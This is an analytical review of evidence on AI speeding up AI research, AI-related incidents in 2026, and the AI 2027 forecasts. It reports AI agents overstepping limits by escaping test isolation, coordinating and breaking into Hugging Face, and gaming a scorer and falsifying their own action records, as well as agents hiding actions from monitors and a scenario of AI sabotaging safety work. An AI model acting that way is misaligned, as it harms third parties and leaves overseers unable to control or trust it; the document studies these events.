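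METR says its estimate may be too high, in part because Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, which fits that explanation. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks, the 1.4 is only weak evidence against a real doubling at Anthropic.

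Unlike metres, the points on the index are also not a fixed unit. A student who passes ten levels of a music exam in one year and twenty in the next is learning twice as fast only if the levels are evenly spaced. If the higher levels are half as far apart, her pace hasn't changed. METR had to make a similar assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

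The official interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and, as Brinsa points out, leaves out this problem. That makes 1.1 a more realistic lower limit than 1.5.

An analyst also has to decide when the faster trend began. Moving that starting point by a single model more than doubled Anthropic's earlier estimates for Mythos Preview. METR's data are better because they include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR could place these alongside the released models by dating each from when most employees gained access to it.

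AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers a program can check, so its scores may rise faster than AI's ability to do research. But METR also saw evidence that growth in AECI had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, forecasts, and details about the bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether a conclusion depended on it.

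Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer explanation by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

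This is a good reason for the redactions if the details would help other laboratories, because METR was investigating the danger that AI will improve too quickly. It is also convenient for the company, which was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the business.

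They have to trust METR instead, and METR itself thinks they have to trust it much more than would be ideal. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also needs companies to give it access again, and it acknowledged that it could lose access by criticising redactions.

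METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic cancelled this part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Anthropic's changing figures

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold Anthropic set itself for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

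The company's position changed quickly in the second half of 2026.

| Document | Anthropic's position on the speed-up |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August risk report, private version | Just under 2, and plausibly more than 2 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
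| Amended share prospectus, early November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | This model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| Second amendment to the prospectus, 10 November | The company has met the threshold |

Brinsa describes both the private and public versions of the August report. In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from that version that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

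METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The figures in the system cards, the technical reports a company issues with its models, come from thezvi. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Someone who looked only at released models would have underestimated the company's pace.

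Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The system card is about one model. In the prospectus, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had concluded from METR's report a few days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

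METR's result does not quite establish this, because the threshold is a doubling of the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI helped much. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

### How much of the research AI leads

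Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from these figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

The share of work Claude led doesn't directly measure how much it sped up research. If Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed amount of work and needed no supervision, all the work could have been done 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if supervision took time, or if Claude led the least important work. Anthropic also used its own models to judge who had led each piece of work, and they might have overstated Claude's contribution. The trend is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, provided the models applied the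 same standard every month.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct it and choose the company's priorities. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. Neither announcement includes a measure of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

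### Evidence against a large effect

AI has done badly when asked to handle a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two machine-learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have found the answers online. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on the one question the team gave it.

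Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result fits METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions alone. It is also consistent with the finding that AI speeds up research, because a person who chooses the question and spots the bad results could still save weeks by leaving the engineering to AI. But it casts doubt on forecasts that treat each AI researcher as a replacement for a human one.

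Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but its agents' success rates rose between March and October. Still, if the gap is widening at Anthropic too, scores that rise twice as fast as before don't show that models are becoming useful to researchers twice as fast.

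Lorica accepts that METR's central finding is significant, but says it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work. The evidence for a doubling comes from only one company. Other laboratories may have gained less from AI, or gained just as much and made less of it public.

These objections make a sustained doubling less certain, but they don't fully explain the acceleration. A slow baseline and generous benchmarks could account for much of the 1.9, but it is harder to explain in this way why the last three unreleased models continue the faster trend. The safest reading of the public evidence seems to be an AI contribution of between 1.2 and 1.7 times. That is enough to shorten forecasts but too little to show that the loop sustains itself.

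### Data that would settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could share without revealing their methods. The most useful would be how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing inside a company, since that would help distinguish progress due to better ideas from progress due to bigger training runs. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. If spending on experiments grew much faster than spending on the AI that designs them, for example, the bottleneck would probably be shifting to computing power.

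They also ask for direct measures of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. This would be more informative than lines of code, but someone has to decide how to assign credit. If a researcher suggests a vague idea and AI makes it work, a company that wants to impress investors will describe the result differently from one that wants to reassure a regulator. Outside reviewers would need to apply the same rule at every company.

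An experiment would give better evidence about cause. A company could randomly assign some research projects to use last year's AI for two months. Reviewers would then compare the results without knowing which projects had used the older AI. This would be like METR's 2025 trial on a larger scale, measuring discoveries instead of time taken. It would be expensive, and teams that share their findings would blur the difference between the two groups. A company racing its competitors would also be reluctant to slow down its researchers.

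Without an experiment, the next few models will provide some evidence. If AI has given Anthropic a one-time boost, the company's models should keep improving at about twice the old rate, or more slowly as ideas get harder to find. If each model is speeding up work on the next, the pace should rise to three or four times the old rate even if the company's staff and computing power grow no faster than before. Outsiders could tell which is happening only if Anthropic kept publishing its unreleased models' scores on benchmarks that are still hard enough to distinguish between the models.

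## Whether rapid gains have produced crises so far

By early December 2026 there had been many incidents involving AI but no known crisis. An incident is something the people involved can clean up, while in a crisis the damage would be more than institutions could absorb, or new problems would arrive before anyone had dealt with the old ones. In July about 700 AI agents broke into another company's computers while trying to pass a test, though nobody had told them to. AI companies disclosed many smaller incidents before the end of the year.

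### AI agents acting without permission

People who fear losing control of AI have long predicted that a system rewarded for good results would pursue them in ways its makers did not want. Many of the superforecasters who doubted this distrusted theoretical arguments and asked for a demonstration, and the July attack came close to being one.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well AI can break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran each agent on an isolated computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents rarely gave up on such tasks and that some tried increasingly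 risky methods. They found a way to leave messages for each other, then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent coordinated others, sending them hundreds of assignments. The 198 unsolved tasks were less than a quarter of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

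The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords for its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to the tests. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept attacking to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had got those answers.

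Investigators disagree about the agents' exact motive. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. On either account they were cheating, and there is no sign that they were seeking power or trying to hurt anyone. That is only slightly reassuring, because a computer failure at a hospital would be just as harmful whatever the motive.

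Some agents also recognised that they were doing something wrong. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its private reasoning, noted that it might be risky, and weighed this against its goal. Others looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated, though it had to use AI, which was often unreliable, to read most of them. Narayanan's picture of people supervising AI the way an operator supervises a crane depends on those records being accurate.

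OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The people in charge of security incidents did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using a message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
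| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | The next day it asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network | It stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected its agents to the attack |

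OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, which had by then already told the public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of circumstances. In later tests, it found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is good evidence about the product customers use, but it is much less reassuring about the laboratory, where the most capable models run first and often with the fewest safeguards.

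The attack was one of several cases. *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) describes unauthorised actions by both companies' models during security tests. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had found four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems. Meta has also disclosed break-ins by its AI.

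On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another research model escaped during training and reached a chatbot on the internet. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected the escape within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours before a person stepped in. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested these claims, and not every loss of control was necessarily a successful attack. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

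The number of incidents may matter more than the damage any one of them did. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be trivial, but someone has to check them. If a company needs three months to review what its agents did in one month, it will fall further behind every month, and incidents could add up to a crisis this way even if no single one is serious.

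Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. She could be wrong about it being the last, because the incidents since July have also been warnings, though smaller ones.

### Cyberattacks

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that he thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Six to 12 months from his prediction is March to September 2027, so the lack of such an attack by December 2026 doesn't count against it.

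AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, found in May 2026 that progress on its cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend. In September it published results from pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. These attacks were simulated, and the public version has safeguards meant to prevent them, but a nearly fivefold increase between models only months apart leaves little time to prepare.

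OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about Astra, naming it on 1 September as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI's 2025 definition of that level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company had first treated a model as "High", one level below, only in February. It still released Astra, but the public version refused advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers got the full capabilities.

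Tests like these can exaggerate what AI would achieve against a real target, since a simulated network may have nobody defending it. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that objection, because the agents got into a working company's systems. However, they started with login details that users had accidentally made public.

The same ability helps defenders, but only if they can install repairs in time. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many popular web programs use, and disclosed it in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They had not released a new version, so everyone using the old one stayed exposed for months.

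It can also be hard to tell whether AI has caused a crisis. In November technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98% sure the failures weren't cyberattacks. The explanations so far are mundane. The aviation failure followed the installation of a router, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Microsoft had run short of network capacity. If officials can't quickly rule out AI in such cases, they may also be slow to recognise a real attack.

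The latest concern is cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), on 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This assessment does not rule out a narrower or later threat.

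### Biological weapons

The fear is that AI will let people with little training make a dangerous virus. Written tests can't show whether it does, because a beginner with perfect instructions can still contaminate a sample or misjudge when cells are ready. The best evidence is a randomised trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers gave 153 novices harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other had only the internet.

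The main measure was the share of people who completed the core set of tasks, which was 5.2% in the group with AI and 6.6% in the group without it. This difference means almost nothing, because it is about four people against five. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher rate.

The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers combined these results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely.

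The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, since hardly anyone in either group finished. It can't rule out a large benefit to the few people who are already nearly competent, who would be more dangerous. It also can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, and there seems to be no comparable trial of them. Such a trial takes months to run and longer to analyse, so at the current pace each result will describe models that people have stopped using.

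No one is known to have caused an outbreak with the help of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because biological attacks were very rare before AI too. If the chance of an attack had risen from 1% a year to 3%, most years would still pass without one.

### Jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will take decades to adapt and do not expect such sudden change.

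Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have been following young American workers. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they still found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Beginners would probably suffer first, because AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from years on the job.

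A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people. If the exposed one shrinks to 90 while the other grows to 111, the gap is 19%, but the exposed occupation has lost only ten jobs and total employment has risen slightly.

AI might not have caused the whole gap either. Many exposed jobs, such as programming, are also easy to do from home, and firms may have become less willing to hire beginners who would have no experienced colleague nearby to teach them. That would produce much the same pattern even without AI. The Stanford economists checked for this in an earlier version of their study and found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole result. Remote work could still explain part of it, since firms' attitudes to it have kept changing.

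If AI were putting large numbers of young people out of work, unemployment among recent graduates should have shown a matching rise, but it has not. Some graduates may be taking jobs they would once have turned down, which would hurt their careers without making them unemployed. This harm would be real and easy for a government to miss, but it is the kind of slow change that societies have absorbed before. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

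### How companies and governments responded

Most superforecasters who thought catastrophe unlikely expected people to react to warnings. The events of 2026 support this up to a point. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, stopped work on others derived from it, and hired outside experts. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

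These decisions delayed the companies in a race where time is very valuable, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as publicity. The delays were also short. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

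Outsiders can't confirm how well the repairs work. In October, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found during a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the flaws that affected safeguards on its products, but the groups had not checked the repairs.

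On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

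The accord had no firm timetable for some of its main promises until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors almost six months after the attack on Hugging Face. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will have nearly tripled in that time, so the auditors will be checking much more capable systems than the ones that prompted the accord.

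States have become more adversarial. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states demanded answers from the company. California has sued for a court order that would make OpenAI stop the alleged misconduct, and for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court order would matter much more, but a lawsuit can take years.

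Some states are also starting to write independent audits into law. For now, Mother Jones reports, organisations like METR get only the access that companies choose to give them. Anthropic has said it will give six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. METR stands by its findings on the July attack, but admits that while writing about it, it worried that harsh criticism might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have had that worry.

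The sceptics were right that a visible failure would make people act, but their argument also requires the action to come soon enough and be strong enough to prevent a worse failure. OpenAI let its tests continue after the June alert and resumed them two days after the 5 July alert. It changed course only once its agents had attacked another company. Governments took longer and have mostly relied on promises. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and the American government has not stopped a company from releasing a model.

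That may be a reasonable response to incidents that did little lasting damage, and a worse attack might prompt a stronger one. But the same response would be much too slow if nobody could repair the next serious failure.

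## AI 2027, a dated prediction followed through its revisions

*AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story leading to a failure that nobody can repair. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 with numerical forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, led the project. Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen worked on it full-time, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team has since moved its dates several times, first later and then earlier.

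### The scenario

Lifland retells the plot in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Through 2025 and 2026, AI agents gradually improve, mainly at programming. By early 2026 they make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as people would alone. In early 2027 AI comes close to doing all the programming at the leading company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain, and China steals the company's model. AI then takes over the rest of the research. It passes human level in about mid-2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

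Meanwhile, OpenBrain's AI develops goals of its own. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and an employee quits and leaks a memo about these signs to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. The story has a different ending for each result of the vote.

If OpenBrain keeps racing, each AI builds a successor that shares its goals instead of people's. Governments and firms come to depend on these systems, and in 2028 robots start building more robots on a huge scale. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a treaty that appears to secure peace but serves only the AIs. In 2030, once AI can survive without people, it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

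If OpenBrain slows down, it spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI. The switch works, though the company has too little time to be sure it will. People survive, but a small group of technology executives and government officials ends up with most of the power.

The team thought the race ending was more likely. They also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics believable.

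A story this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere. Lifland recalls thinking there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would develop the particular goals it has in the scenario. The order and pace of events are fairer tests, because the team tried to make those parts of the story as likely as possible.

### What the year 2027 meant

For most of the team, 2027 was close to the *mode*, the single most likely year, not the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 43% over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2029. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2027.

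Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when work on the scenario began, but had moved to 2028 by publication. The others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

Press reports often omitted this distinction. In January 2026, after the team published a new model, the Croatian news site tportal presented 2027 as the team's original prediction in *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*. It also quoted Kokotajlo explaining that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 all along.

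Others confused the milestones. The Japanese editor 一色 (Isshiki) headlined an article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"). But the model's date of May 2031 was for AI that could do a company's programming. In the model, AI must then learn to direct research, and after that to match experts in other fields.

### How the forecasting model works

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, gives each of these steps its own milestone.

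| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace a leading AI project's entire programming staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Replace all its human researchers too |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Surpass the best people by twice as much as they surpass the typical professional |

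To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length at which the forecaster thinks AI could do all the programming. It then adjusts the trend for a probable slowdown in the growth of chips, money and staff, which delays the date, and for AI's own help with research, which brings it forward. The model also allows each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last.

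Even after AI automates programming, people still have to decide which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The team calls this skill *research taste*. If a laboratory has enough computers for 100 experiments a month and five are useful, writing code faster won't help much once the computers are all in use. Choosing experiments so that ten are useful doubles the rate of discovery with the same chips. The time from AC to SAR therefore depends on how good AI's taste is when it automates programming, how fast that taste improves, and how short the project is of computing power.

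After that, the AI researchers improve themselves. In this model, their self-improvement speeds up without more chips only if their research taste improves faster than good ideas run out. The team runs the model many times with different assumptions, and in some runs self-improvement stalls until the company gets more computing power.

The scenario goes from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year. In December 2025, Lifland gave only a 30% chance that the transition would happen that fast or faster, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. The team admitted that many of the model's numbers were intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff would start, and didn't trust it very much on either.

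### Titotal's criticism of the original model

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the code of the model published with the scenario. The model predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", able to code 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and assumed the next doubling would take 4.5 months. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% of the weight to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

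Each doubling on that curve takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 4.5 months, so even an endless series of them adds up to only 45 months (4.5 / 0.1). The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. As titotal pointed out, the curve would reach tasks of a trillion years before the end of 2029 even if AI began with tasks of a nanosecond. Someone tried a milder version in the full simulation, replacing the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, which suggests that the forecast depends too little on AI's current abilities to be a good guide.

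The forecast depended heavily on the 10% figure, yet the model included no uncertainty about it, and titotal found little argument for it. METR's past measurements couldn't justify it either. When titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

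The formula for how much AI speeds up research was also doubtful. Applied to past years, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated the speedup from AI over that period at 3% to 30%. A widely shared graph of the team's prediction did not come from the model.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He dropped one of the arguments for the curve, treated the 10% as uncertain in a new version, and agreed that the graph did not represent the model, but he still disagreed about method. The team continues to expect faster-than-exponential growth because AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Titotal replies that AI able to do a task that takes a person a thousand years would already be extremely powerful, so the curve need not reach infinity.

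The choice of curve still mattered after the revisions. When a reader set the December 2025 model so that doublings don't get easier as the time horizon grows, the model predicted the automated coder would arrive in 2042. Titotal's criticism undermines the precision of the original forecast, but it doesn't establish a later date, because the slower curves are no better supported.

### Later, then earlier

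| Date | What the team published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario and original model | 2028, for the intelligence explosion | 2030, for the superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | A new model, with full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the old one | Late 2029, for AC | Mid-2032, for AC |
| February 2026 | A grading of the scenario's 2025 predictions: about 65% of the predicted pace | no new figure | no new figure |
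| April 2026 | An earlier forecast | Mid-2028, for AC | Mid-2030, for AC |
| August 2026 | A slightly earlier forecast, and a new grading of 70–90% | November 2027, for AC | January 2030, for AC |
| 10 November 2026 | A much earlier forecast | 2027, for SAR | 2027, for SAR |

The December delay came mostly from a better model of how AI speeds up research, not from disappointing news about AI. In the new model, AI that cannot yet do all the programming speeds up research less than it did in the original. Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's, because he had distrusted the original and put his median more than a year later than its result.

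In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the scenario's. If something was predicted to happen after 12 months and happened after 16, events were moving at 75% of the predicted speed. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's in February and raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's explosive year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

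An average like this can hide a large miss. The scenario depends on AI speeding up research, and at the February grading, progress on that measure was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the higher average. The AI Futures Project explained in August that it had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall came from overestimating the starting point.

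The team found other misses in its August grading. China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority, both of which happen by mid-2026 in the scenario. The public cared less about AI than predicted, according to the survey the team had chosen. In the scenario, the leading company's security is good enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The team doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that level, since neither was secure against its own AI agents. But the best Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six months in the scenario.

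The April revision followed faster progress by coding agents. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, both forecasters shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. This reduced the number of doublings still needed by more than one and a half.

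By August the team wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knew which length would correspond to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

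The evidence for these inputs is weak. A METR study earlier in 2026 had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2, with the same doubling time, moves the forecast for the automated coder to spring 2030. The team got its doubling time partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. They argue, correctly, that a steady exaggeration would not distort the rate of growth, but the lower figure was a median from heavy users of Claude Code and the higher one was a different kind of average, so the two surveys may not be comparable.

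A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging, but the same person had chosen the numbers for each method. The team acknowledged that a wish to confirm existing views might have influenced those choices.

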